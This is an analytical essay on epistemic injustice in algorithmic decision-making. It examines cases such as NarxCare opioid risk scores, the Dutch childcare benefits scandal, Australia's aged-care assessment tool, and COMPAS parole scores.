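Doctors disbelieved patients long before risk scores existed. The commentator Gillett accused Pozzi of idealising medicine without machine learning, and noted that traditional psychiatry is far from free of epistemic injustice. Pozzi's reply, *Further remarks on testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (2023), addresses this objection and the related claim that injustice caused by software does not differ much from injustice between people. She denies that she meant to present ordinary practice as fair, and her first paper cites research showing that doctors often underestimate women's pain and undertreat Black patients. But the objection still has force in Kathryn's case, because the member of staff might have distrusted a young woman with a history of opioids and sedatives whatever the screen showed. Researchers could measure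 how much a score adds to doctors' distrust by showing them the same patient and prescriptions, with the score visible to only half of the doctors.

In her reply, Pozzi also answers the charge that she had failed to connect her argument to automation bias, which the critic considered the core of the problem. She mentions automation bias in her first paper but says little about how it relates to a loss of credibility. A doctor with automation bias might overestimate Kathryn's risk of an overdose and still believe that she was in agony. The score alone can't lead the doctor to conclude that she was dishonest, but the stigma of addiction could. A doctor who reads "high risk" as "addict", and assumes that addicts lie to get drugs, has a prejudice of the kind Fricker requires. Pozzi mentions this stigma only as an added complication, but it may be the best answer to Hummel's demand for evidence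 of prejudice, if researchers can show that doctors reason this way.

Burns, in *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, thinks that formal tools could make medicine fairer. Researchers can rerun a well-documented model and test it for bias, but nobody can examine exactly how a doctor's biases affected a past decision. Burns calls a system rigorous if people can question it at least as fully as they could question a person doing the same job. He concedes that current opioid scores may not meet this standard, so his argument supports building better tools but does little to defend NarxCare. Even a rigorous model would still count Kathryn's dogs' drugs as hers, since it would treat her the same as everyone else with her record.

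In *Epistemic Injustice and Algorithmic Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare*, Byrnes and Spear (2023) describe the patient's position as "two against one". She already had to persuade a doctor with more medical knowledge and power, and now she must also overcome the authority people give to automated systems. In Kathryn's case, both a hospital and a gynaecologist had turned against her, which may have made the odds look even worse. But if the doctors were relying on the score, their agreement with it was not independent evidence, just as a police officer's agreement with a face match he has just seen is not.

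The popularity of a score can mislead doctors in a similar way. McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, imagine a surgical patient who has safely managed her endometriosis with opioids for more than a decade. Her physician knows that many other doctors use the algorithm, so concludes that she must be an unreliable narrator and refuses to prescribe. The physician assumes that somebody has checked how well the score works.

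### How accurate the overdose score is

Bamboo Health gives its overdose score a precision of 75 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged people for whom the prediction comes true, so this seems to mean that three quarters of flagged patients die of an overdose. That cannot be right. The company also reports that the score identified 57 per cent of the people who died and correctly cleared 81 per cent of those who didn't, which means that it wrongly flagged 19 per cent. The precision is 75 per cent only if the two groups are the same size:

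0.57 ÷ (0.57 + 0.19) = 75%

The company's data contained about 100 survivors for every death. At that ratio, the precision is

0.57 ÷ (0.57 + 100 × 0.19) = 3%

Even among patients who scored 800 or more, 32 had died and 192 had not. The share who die in ordinary practice is probably lower, because the company's researchers chose how many survivors to include. A 3 per cent risk of death would still be serious enough to justify a frank conversation or a supply of naloxone, the drug that reverses an opioid overdose, but it would not justify assuming that the patient is lying.

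The score performed worse when the company tested it on about 400 deaths in another state between 2017 and 2023. More than half of the people who died had scores below 200, the lowest band. By then illicit opioids, which don't appear in prescription records, were causing a much larger share of deaths.

Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild the score from the published list of inputs. Using California's prescription database and a large set of insurance claims, they built models with a precision of between 1 and 32 per cent. They suggest that Bamboo Health may have used undisclosed inputs, or accidentally let information about the outcome leak into its training data. Base rates are a more likely explanation for much of the gap. About 1 per cent of the Californian patients had the predicted outcome, compared with one in nine patients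 in the insurance data. At Bamboo Health's own true-positive rate of 57 per cent and false-positive rate of 19 per cent, precision would be about 3 per cent in California and 27 per cent in the insurance data, both well within the range that Wang and colleagues found. The comparison is also inexact because their models predicted addiction treatment and opioid-related harm instead of overdose deaths.

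The economist Angela Kilby found the same problem when she simulated the score with insurance records from about 7 million people. Only 11 per cent of the patients her model placed in the top 1 per cent for risk had a diagnosis of opioid addiction. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe needs to know how much withholding the next prescription would reduce the patient's risk of addiction, but Kilby told WIRED that a high score did not indicate this.

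### Effects on patients and the regulator's position

A score with low precision could still help if doctors responded to it sensibly. McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, found three public studies of NarxCare's overdose score, all on patients from Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. The score was somewhat predictive, about as good as simpler warning signs, but nobody had tested whether using it made patients better off. The US health service for veterans ran randomised evaluations of its own tool, STORM, and the tool's developers found that it predicted less well for women, older people and non-white veterans. McElfresh and colleagues found no public study that had looked for such differences in NarxCare. A later review, *Are Treatment Services Ready for the Use of Big Data Analytics*, reports no evidence that NarxCare is safe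 or reduces overdose deaths.

The company has reported that opioid prescribing fell about 10 per cent faster in six states after they introduced NarxCare. This shows that the software changed what doctors did, but not that patients benefited. WIRED reports that among people with long-term opioid prescriptions, those whose doctors stop the drug without an effective alternative have nearly three times the risk of dying of an overdose. Stopping may not cause all of the extra deaths, because doctors may be more likely to stop prescribing to patients who were already in danger.

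NarxCare has never needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. The law exempts some software that only supports a professional's judgement. In 2022 the FDA wrote that software giving a risk score for a specific disease or condition did not qualify. The Center for U.S. Policy then petitioned the agency to declare NarxCare a misbranded device and order a recall. The FDA rejected the petition in July 2023 as outside the scope of its petition process, according to Anson's *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*, so it did not decide whether NarxCare was a device.

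The FDA has since relaxed its position. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency deleted the statement about risk scores in January 2026. Wang and colleagues still relied on it a month later. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against certain risk scores, such as one that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A prediction for the next 24 hours would still need review.

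Doctors must also be able to review the basis of a recommendation for themselves. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives 32 examples of software that counts as a device, and none is an opioid score. One is a breast-screening tool, which counts as a device partly because doctors can't see which variables influenced its advice. The guidance doesn't settle whether NarxCare has the same problem. Critics could point to its unpublished formula, while Bamboo Health could reply that doctors can see every prescription behind the score.

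### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A risk model, the suspicions of fraud teams and a harsh repayment rule each did separate damage in the Dutch scandal, though people often blame an algorithm for all of it. The benefits office, part of the tax authority, introduced the model in 2013. It used machine learning to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials were not told why an application had scored highly. Such an official knows that a parent is under suspicion but not which of her statements to check, so the parent can't clear herself by explaining any particular fact.

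The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had used whether a person had Dutch nationality as one of its indicators. The benefits office did not need this information to assess risk, and the authority called its use unlawful and discriminatory. The authority also found that the office had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities long after it should have deleted them, and still held them for about 1.4 million people in 2018. It fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021.

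Fraud teams also chose targets without the model. If they suspected a childminding agency of organised fraud, they could stop the benefits of all its customers. In 2014 they did this to more than 200 families who used one agency in Eindhoven. An official advisory committee later called the office's conduct institutional bias, meaning it had treated parents as guilty from the start. Officials sometimes searched by nationality too. After a report of possible fraud by a group of Ghanaian nationals, they looked up every applicant with that nationality.

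The rule that one discrepancy could cost a parent the whole benefit applied to parents of any nationality, however the office had selected them. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 of her own share of the childcare costs could owe the full €10,000, even if the official believed everything she said. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

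Hulstijn and colleagues link officials' dismissal of parents' complaints to how the office treated its records. People normally expect a record to match the facts, and correct it if it doesn't. Here officials treated the record as authoritative, and a parent who disagreed had to find outside evidence that officials would accept. Often there was none, and the dispute became what Hulstijn and colleagues call "a game of trust". A parent whom the office had already marked as a likely fraudster was badly placed to win that trust, for much the same reason as Kathryn.

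A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned a month later. In 2022 ministers acknowledged institutional racism in the tax authority. The state has recognised more than 30,000 parents as victims and set a minimum payment of €30,000 for each, but working out their full losses has taken years.

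### Where the evidence of prejudice is strongest

The Dutch findings establish discrimination by nationality in deciding whom to investigate, but not that officials believed foreign parents less than Dutch ones once the parents had explained themselves. Complaints would have been rejected in the same way if officials had dismissed every parent's explanation, regardless of nationality. The Dutch experiments on selective adherence gave mixed results, so they don't answer the question either. Researchers could get better evidence from old case files by comparing flagged parents who had sent in similar paperwork and checking whether officials accepted it less often from those without Dutch nationality.

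No regulator has made a comparable finding about NarxCare. Race, sex and disability are not among the published inputs to its overdose score. Seriously ill patients tend to see more doctors and take more drugs, which can raise their scores. WIRED cites a study in which 20 per cent of the patients most likely to be flagged for "doctor shopping" had cancer. That is unfair to sick people, but it could happen without anyone being prejudiced against them. The evidence that a score changed how somebody heard a patient is more direct than anything in the Dutch findings, because the member of staff cited Kathryn's scores while telling her that her real problem was not pain. But that evidence is limited to Kathryn's own account of one conversation.

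## When staff who believe the person cannot change the result

Kathryn's doctors could have kept treating her pain if they had believed her. In Australia, the law forbids an aged-care assessor to change the computer's result, even if the assessor believes everything an older woman says about her needs and agrees that the result gives her too little help.

### How the Integrated Assessment Tool sets home-care funding

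Since 1 November 2025, the Australian government has paid for older people's care at home through Support at Home, which has eight main funding levels worth about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool. The tool contains 11 separately validated tests, according to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*. One algorithm turns the answers into a funding level, and another sets the person's priority for funding.

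The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the funding algorithm as "rules-based", not machine learning. Experts looked at assessment answers and scored how much support each person would need, and the designers built the rules from those scores. Open Forum points out that experts can disagree about this even when they use good tests, and that the error rates of the 11 tests compound. If each test were right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 11 would be right for only 57 per cent of people (0.95 to the power of 11). This calculation overstates the problem, because a small error in one test may not change the funding level and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. But errors that all lean the same way add up, and the algorithm may systematically give people less than experts would. Nobody has studied how well these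 assessments predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them.

Assessors can also type notes into free-text fields. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, department official Julia Atkinson told a Senate inquiry that the algorithm does not use these notes. They help the assessor write a support plan, which advises the person on how to use the funding the algorithm allows.

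A simpler, invented tool shows what this leaves out. Suppose it records only whether someone can walk, wash and dress without help. Two women give the same answers, but one has had mild arthritis for ten years and the other has motor neurone disease and will probably need help with all three within months. The assessor explains this in the notes. If x stands for the coded answers and z for the notes, the funding level is

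L = f(x)

and the two women get the same level whatever z contains. Improving the rule f cannot separate them unless someone also adds a question about the future. Senator Paul Scarr used the case of a real person with the disease, who wanted more support, to illustrate his concern that assessors cannot override the tool (Scarr, in *Senate Speech*).

### What the assessor still decides

An assessment delegate formally makes the decision. Another senator, David Pocock, asked what delegates were for if they couldn't change what the computer gave them. Atkinson replied that the delegate decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the information in it accurately represents the person. A delegate can therefore correct a wrong answer, but has nothing to correct if every answer is right and the funding is still too low.

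A sympathetic assessor who cannot change the tool's result has a reason to alter the answers she enters instead. She might record that a man needs help to wash when he manages alone, because she knows he needs money for something the tool doesn't count. There is no evidence that assessors do this. But if some did, their clients would get more than equally needy clients whose assessors recorded accurate answers, and the department would be collecting false data about people's needs.

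HelloCare (2026) reports that assessors went into the new system believing they could apply clinical judgement to the algorithm's results. They had been able to override it during the trials. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, regards the final version as a fundamental betrayal of what the group intended. Officials told the Senate that the government decided to remove the override before the 2024–25 budget. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include an email headed "Dot points on override", which a staff member marked as highly important and sent less than three weeks before the launch. The department evidently expected questions about the override.

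By April 2026 assessors were complaining that the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgement, and hundreds of older people had reported being downgraded, according to Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). One campaigner's partner, who has a brain tumour, went from level 3 of 4 under the old system to level 3 of 8 under the new one, which the campaigner calls a fraction of the support. The campaigner's petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, says they will have to give up the physiotherapy that keeps the partner walking.

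Such accounts can't establish how often the tool is wrong, because people satisfied with their funding rarely start petitions. Assessors' disagreements with it would be better evidence, but when senators asked how often delegates had challenged a result, officials couldn't answer.

### Consistency and cost

Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the inquiry that the old system had given people with similar clinical needs very different help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 about 20 to 25 per cent of approved packages were at the highest of the four levels, but the figure reached 60 per cent in some parts of the country. Clients had also built up A$4 billion in unspent funds, which Pugh took as a sign that some had been getting more than they needed.

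The regional gap is the better argument. Older or sicker populations might explain some of it, but they are unlikely to explain a difference that large. The unspent money is more ambiguous, because a client may be saving for an emergency or unable to find a carer.

The algorithm gives the same level to people with the same recorded answers. However, assessors do about 24 per cent of assessments by telephone, where they can't watch someone try to get out of a chair, so people with the same needs may have different answers recorded. The government also moved existing clients into the new programme without reassessing them, because officials thought it impractical. Two neighbours with identical needs can therefore have different funding because one applied earlier.

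Letting assessors override the tool would make the results more accurate only if they corrected more mistakes than they added. Suppose the tool puts 100 of every 1,000 people at the wrong level. Assessors correct 60 of those mistakes but wrongly change 5 per cent of the 900 correct results, which adds 45 new ones. The total falls from 100 to 85. If they wrongly change 10 per cent of the correct results, it rises to 130. A government with evidence that its assessors added more mistakes than they corrected could defend the ban on grounds of accuracy. The trials were a good opportunity to collect that evidence, because assessors could still override the tool.

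Even accurate overrides might be expensive, because an assessor sitting in someone's living room will probably find it easier to raise a level than to lower one. The department has stressed that its funding is limited. But a government that cannot afford to meet everyone's needs can tell people so and pay less at each level, without rejecting the assessor's account of what they need.

### The Ombudsman's report and the Senate's bill

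The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry into the tool in April 2026. In *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Australian Human Rights Commission called human oversight, transparency and review essential. The government began its own rapid review in June, according to SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026), an article about a man who died after the system had given him a low priority. In the *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026), the Inspector-General of Aged Care listed flaws in the tool, long waits and rising prices among the reasons the programme was not yet delivering what the government intended.

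EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026, which found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors had no authority to replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and the department had not adequately explained to the public how answers produced results. The Ombudsman said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box".

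The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations from the Robodebt inquiry. One was for a route to review, plain-language explanations and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other was for a body to monitor and audit such decisions. Critics had likened the changes to Robodebt months earlier. The independent MP Monique Ryan asked the minister in February whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan (2026), in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*), and Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's advisory panel, made a similar comparison. The legal position is different because Robodebt's officials raised debts that the law did not support, whereas aged-care delegates are obeying a law that forbids them to depart from the algorithm.

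The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or work out how many people had received a wrong one. The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This may explain why Aged Care Guide, reporting on a separate Senate hearing, says the department never trialled the algorithm before the launch. A trial of the questions in which assessors can override the answer does not show how the final system works without that override.

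The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. This could help someone with a rare, fast-moving disease, but it would help people with ordinary frailty much less if the algorithm slightly underestimates what all of them need, because their circumstances would not be exceptional. An independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of 2027.

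The opposition's aged care spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, has introduced a bill to restore the override, and 21 federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter calling for human oversight. According to the campaigner's petition, the Senate has passed a bill to do this and the government is blocking it in the lower house.

### Care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas took the same decision away from its nurses almost ten years earlier. Until January 2016, state nurses judged how many hours of help at home a disabled person should get from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. After that, a nurse still visited and worked through a questionnaire of more than 200 items, but software used about 60 of them to put the person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. The state defended the new system as more objective than the nurses' judgements.

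Colin Lecher described the results in The Verge in 2018. Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, eat and use the toilet. Her care allowance fell from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. When clients asked what had happened, nurses told them the computer had decided. One nurse recorded that an amputee had no problems with his feet. A difference of one point on a few items could reduce someone's care by dozens of hours a month.

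The nurses could see that Dobbs and others needed more help than the software allowed, but neither they nor their clients could see how it had reached its answer. Litigation by Legal Aid of Arkansas exposed two mistakes by the company that installed the algorithm. It had used a version that didn't account for diabetes problems, and it had coded cerebral palsy wrongly. The coding mistake affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours. Anyone who had compared Dobbs's needs with the hours she was allowed might have suspected a fault two years earlier.

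In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order that stopped officials from applying the new method to the people who had sued. They had presented evidence that they had gone without food, stayed in soiled clothes and faced a greater risk of falling. In May 2018, trial judge Wendell Griffen struck down the rule because the state had not given the public proper notice. The state later replaced the algorithm, but under his ruling a state that gave proper notice could have adopted the same algorithm, with the same ban on nurses' judgement.

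### Idaho's secret formula

Idaho used a statistical formula, fitted to past records, to set yearly budgets for adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise have qualified for care in an institution. An assessor recorded each person's abilities and needs, and the formula calculated a budget from them. In 2011 and 2012 many people's budgets fell, some by as much as 30 per cent, although their needs had not changed. When their lawyers asked how the state had calculated the new figures, officials refused to explain because the formula was a trade secret.

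A federal court made Idaho disclose the formula. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, whose Idaho branch brought the case, wrote in 2017 that experts then found the state had thrown out about two thirds of its historical records before building the formula. The discarded records had data-entry errors and figures that made no sense. The experts also found that the formula gave different results in different parts of the state for no reason anyone could identify.

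Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) that the budget tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, which violated their constitutional right to due process. He ordered the state to fix the tool, test it regularly, and give people better explanations and more help with appeals. Idaho agreed to develop a new method in a settlement that the court approved the next year.

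This ruling went further than the one in Arkansas because it dealt with the quality of the calculation. It also shows a limit of overrides. An assessor with the power to raise a budget could have protected her own clients without knowing what was wrong with the formula, but clients with less observant assessors would have stayed on the wrong amount. She also saw only a few people at a time, so she could hardly have noticed that budgets varied by region. Finding a fault that affected everyone required the formula and the state's records.

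### Targets for following a forecast

An institution can officially allow staff to disagree with an output while making it risky to do so. nH Predict is software from naviHealth, a company that the American insurer UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It compares a patient who has left hospital with a database of about six million earlier patients to forecast how long they will need nursing home care. UnitedHealth has used it for older people who get Medicare, the federal health insurance for over-65s, through one of its private plans.

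Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in the medical news outlet STAT in November 2023 that managers had set targets for keeping to these forecasts. According to internal documents and former employees, case managers had to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the forecast length in 2022 and within 1 per cent in 2023. Staff who missed the target could be disciplined or fired.

Suppose a case manager has 30 patients with an average forecast of 20 days, or 600 days altogether. If the target applies to her whole caseload, 3 per cent gives her 18 extra days to distribute and 1 per cent gives her 6. One patient who gets an infection and needs another week would use up all of the smaller allowance. The case manager might fully accept that neither this patient nor the next can go home, but she could only approve extra days for both by sending somebody else home early.

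Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota the same month. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. The complaint alleges that the insurer stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, over his doctor's objections, and that his family then paid for his care for about a year until he died. It also alleges that the company used the forecast in place of doctors' judgement and knew that few patients would appeal.

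UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The company says it is a guide that helps families and care providers plan what a patient will need, and that its doctors decide what to pay for under Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Even if a doctor makes the final decision, the forecast could still determine when a case is reviewed and what the doctor is advised to do, if a case manager sends the file on the forecast date with a recommendation to stop payment. Investigators for a US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for requests for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. They could not show that nH Predict caused the rise, and the company was also automating other parts of the process.

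In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The plan documents had promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, so the court could examine whether the insurer had kept that promise and would not have to rule on anyone's medical needs. Tunheim did not decide whether the allegations were true. Since 2024 Medicare's rules have required insurers to base these decisions on each patient's circumstances, and the agency that runs Medicare has told them that an algorithm's prediction is not enough on its own.

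### Can there be testimonial injustice without a prejudiced hearer?

When an Australian assessor agrees that her client needs more help, she gives the client due credibility, so by Fricker's definition no testimonial injustice occurs between them.

The prejudiced hearers in the definition could be the officials and politicians who removed the override. They might have assumed that old people exaggerate, or that nurses are too soft-hearted to be trusted with public money. The second assumption would explain why they discounted the professionals as well as the clients. But the government had some evidence for its stated worry about generous assessors, because in some regions 60 per cent of packages were at the top level. Fricker's prejudiced hearer resists evidence, and nobody has shown that these officials did.

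The assessor has lost authority, which is different from credibility. The philosopher J. L. Austin noted that when an umpire calls a player out, the call settles the matter for the purposes of the game. Rae Langton later used the contrast between an umpire and a bystander to explain how people can speak and yet be unable to do something with their words. A bystander can shout "out" and be right, and everyone nearby may believe him, but the score stays the same. When the assessor could override the tool, she had an umpire's authority. Now her statement that a client "needs level six" has no more authority than a bystander's opinion, however many years she has worked as a nurse. The client can also no longer change the result by persuading her.

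In Bayesian terms, a rule that sets funding from the coded answers alone treats everything else the client and the assessor say as if it had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it carried no evidence. The department then acts as if their statements were worthless, even if no one who works there believes that.

In a 2020 chapter on the vices of institutions, Fricker describes something similar called inferential inertia, in which an organisation takes in information but fails to draw the conclusions it should. The free-text notes fit this well, because the department has the assessor's account of the client's illness on file and sets her funding without it. The idea can apply without a prejudiced listener, but applying it still requires a reason to think the organisation should have used the information. If overrides did produce more mistakes than they corrected, ignoring the notes when setting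 funding might be the best available policy.

A sceptic could also compare the assessor to a judge who has to impose a fixed sentence. The judge may believe that a thief stole to feed her children and still have to send her to prison. People may call that law cruel, but they rarely say that it wrongs the thief as a knower, because it leaves her account of the facts intact and only limits what the judge can do about it. A rule that gave every disabled person twenty hours of help a week would be similar, because nobody applying it would be contradicting the man who says he needs thirty-five.

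The comparison works less well when an institution presents its figure as a finding about the person. Arkansas claimed to have measured Dobbs's needs more objectively than her nurses had, so its figure of 32 hours contradicted what she and the nurses knew about her days. The Australian tool is harder to classify because it combines tests of what people can do with a decision about how much public money to spend on each level of need. A client who gets a low level can't tell whether the government thinks she needs little help or has decided not to pay for more.

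If the reports about their targets are accurate, UnitedHealth's case managers have more incentive than the assessors to doubt the people they serve. An assessor gains nothing by doubting her client, because her opinion has no effect on the funding. A case manager who believes that a patient is too weak to go home has to choose between helping the patient and protecting her own job, and she could avoid the choice by deciding that the patient is exaggerating. De Bruin would call that a motivated belief. If targets lead staff to think this way, penalizing them for believing patients may eventually make them believe patients less.

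## When people lack the reasons and the words to object

A case manager can only disbelieve patients who object, and many people never do because they can't say what is wrong with an output. Ruth struggled because nobody told her that the program had counted two pay reports. Another claimant might receive the full calculation and be unable to follow it. Someone else might know what happened to her but have no word for it that others would recognise, like women who suffered sexual harassment before the term existed. Writers on epistemic injustice sometimes treat all three as hermeneutical injustice, although a better letter would have solved Ruth's problem, while those women needed a concept that nobody had yet.

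### Secret scores and a prisoner who compared answers

People may not know that software played a part in a decision. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), Terry Carney imagines a flawed future welfare scheme and first asks how citizens would find out that automation might be the flaw. Some doctors hide this from patients on purpose. Pozzi's *Automated opioid risk scores* quotes a clinician who kept the prescription database "secret as much as possible". Another would fetch the report and tell patients who seemed to be lying that they hadn't been honest, which is harsher but lets patients know what they have to dispute.

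Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, argue that opacity can itself harm people as knowers. Following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, they call a process epistemically opaque if a person cannot reasonably track how it gets from its inputs to its result. People who can't inspect a process, whether because it is too complex or because a company keeps it secret, can't find its mistakes or offer relevant counter-evidence. Symons and Alvarado think this diminishes those people as knowers, and that it becomes an injustice when they are subordinate to whoever uses the system.

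Their main example is Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in New York with a model record of rehabilitation. The parole board denied him parole, citing his score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending from a questionnaire and other data. The formula was a trade secret, but Rodriguez compared his score and answers with those of fellow prisoners and worked out that one answer had probably raised his score. His supervisor agreed and wrote to ask for a reassessment, but the score did not change.

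A simplified formula shows why he needed the other prisoners. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the answers:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A prisoner who knows his own answers (x) and score (S) has one equation and n unknown weights (w), so he can't tell which answer did the damage. If he finds someone who gave the same answers to every question except number k, he can subtract one score from the other and get

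wₖ = (S − S′) ÷ (xₖ − x′ₖ)

Real prisoners rarely match so closely, and COMPAS may not use a simple sum, so Rodriguez could identify only a likely cause. Symons and Alvarado accept that nobody outside the company can confirm he was right without the formula.

Symons and Alvarado say Rodriguez's case began as a hermeneutical injustice. But Rodriguez and his supervisor both knew what an unfair score was. He lacked the formula's weights, which the company had. Symons and Alvarado distinguish epistemic injustice from the unfair distribution of goods such as education and information, and withholding a formula looks like the latter. They could reply that officials would never rely on a secret formula to judge people they respected. That may be true, but the company also kept the formula from the parole board and the lawyers. Symons and Alvarado call only Rodriguez's ignorance unjust, because he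 alone was subject to the decision. This explains why the secrecy hurt him most, but it doesn't show that he lacked a concept.

Symons and Alvarado also imagine a dean who uses commercial software to decide whether an art historian is worth keeping. The head of department suspects that the software ignores exhibition catalogues, which count for a lot in art history, but can't check. Symons and Alvarado then replace the software with an outside consultant who has a checklist and a calculator, and say that the head of department could now object to the criteria. That is true only if the consultant shows the head the checklist. A consultant who kept it secret would leave the head as helpless as the software did, so disclosing the criteria is the solution in both versions.

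### Explanations that don't help

Disclosure can fail if the person can't use the information. RealKM's *Giving language to the people* (2019) quotes an Australian who disputed a Robodebt debt and received a spreadsheet that "made no sense" and wasn't broken down by fortnight. The person called five times and spoke to three officials who couldn't explain it, one who had never heard of it and one who was extremely confusing. It would have been more useful to tell the person, in one sentence, that the software had divided a year's pay by 26. Anyone with irregular work could have seen from that what was wrong.

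For other outputs, even a true and simple explanation may not be enough. Milano and Prunkl, in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, describe a job applicant who is told that she lacked some qualification and accepts it, although statistics would show that the employer's policy unfairly affects people like her. Suppose 100 men and 100 women, all equally able, apply for a job, and software rejects anyone who has taken a career break of more than a year. Forty of the women and ten of the men have done so. Each of the 50 rejected applicants gets the correct reason and can check it against their CV. But a woman who knows only why the software rejected her cannot discover that it rejects women four times as often as men.

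Milano and Prunkl say such explanations may involve "a form of gaslighting". That term seems too strong if the employer hasn't noticed the pattern either. It fits better when the stated reason had nothing to do with the rejection, which Milano and Prunkl think can also happen.

### Epistemic fragmentation

The rejected woman would have to compare her experience with other applicants', and Milano and Prunkl argue that personalised systems make this difficult. They define *epistemic fragmentation* as a state in which people have little or no access to information about one another's circumstances, including what others see. People at a seminar know that everyone there hears the same talk, whereas someone watching videos YouTube recommends doesn't know what it recommends to anyone else.

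Comparison matters because people often develop concepts together. Carmita Wood, the woman in Fricker's example of sexual harassment, came to understand what had happened to her after she met Lin Farley, who taught a seminar at Cornell University. Farley's students had been discussing unwanted sexual advances, and the term "sexual harassment" came out of such conversations. Milano and Prunkl say that fragmentation can interfere with forming a concept. They say it can also prevent uptake, where decision-makers never adopt a concept that the people affected already use, and application, where everyone knows the concept but a person doesn't see that it describes her. Their example of the last is Aimee, a character in the television series *Sex Education*, who doesn't recognise an attack on a bus as sexual assault until her friends get her to talk about it.

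Two of their examples are consistent with the argument. Researchers found that Google showed fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs to users whose settings said they were female. Other researchers found that an American healthcare algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. The people affected didn't raise the alarm in either case. But two cases that researchers happened to find can't show how often the people affected spot such patterns themselves.

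Milano and Prunkl treat a woman who sees advertisements only for low-paid jobs as an example of failed uptake. On their account, the concept of discrimination is available to her, but she is too isolated to connect it with what she sees. But her difficulty seems to be simply that she has no evidence of discrimination. She would probably recognise it at once if she saw the advertisements shown to men. Like Rodriguez, she needs disclosure, but hers has to include information about other people.

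That conflicts with privacy. The tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals left its first-level decisions unpublished partly to protect privacy, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. Few people would want the details of their debts published, but the secrecy also kept recipients from comparing cases. Milano and Prunkl accept that fragmentation can be welcome, since anonymity lets people explore ideas safely. For social media, they suggest searchable archives of what different audiences see, which would reveal patterns without identifying anyone.

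Targeted advertising can affect which concepts people encounter as well as which facts. *Beyond Distributive Justice* (2026) argues that advertising systems can keep relevant concepts from some groups and repeatedly show other groups simplified or skewed versions. For instance, if advertisements for free debt advice never reached benefit recipients, some might never learn that a person can dispute a government debt. This is closer to what Fricker described, though other people would still be using the concept.

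### When a score changes what a word means

A word can also be widely known and still not fit the person it is supposed to describe. In Edmund White's autobiographical novel *A Boy's Own Story*, which Fricker discusses, the narrator knows the word "homosexual" but can't recognise himself in what people in the 1950s took it to mean. Pozzi thinks opioid risk scores put patients in a similar position. Medicine has a definition of addiction, but in her view the software in effect substitutes its own, which neither doctors nor patients can change.

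She calls this *automated hermeneutical appropriation*. It occurs when a machine learning system establishes meanings without human oversight, which damages people's ability to understand and communicate with one another. She sets three conditions for showing that it leads to hermeneutical injustice. The system must have unwarranted authority over meanings, this authority must obstruct understanding and communication, and this must put people at a considerable disadvantage, particularly groups that already have little say in how others describe them.

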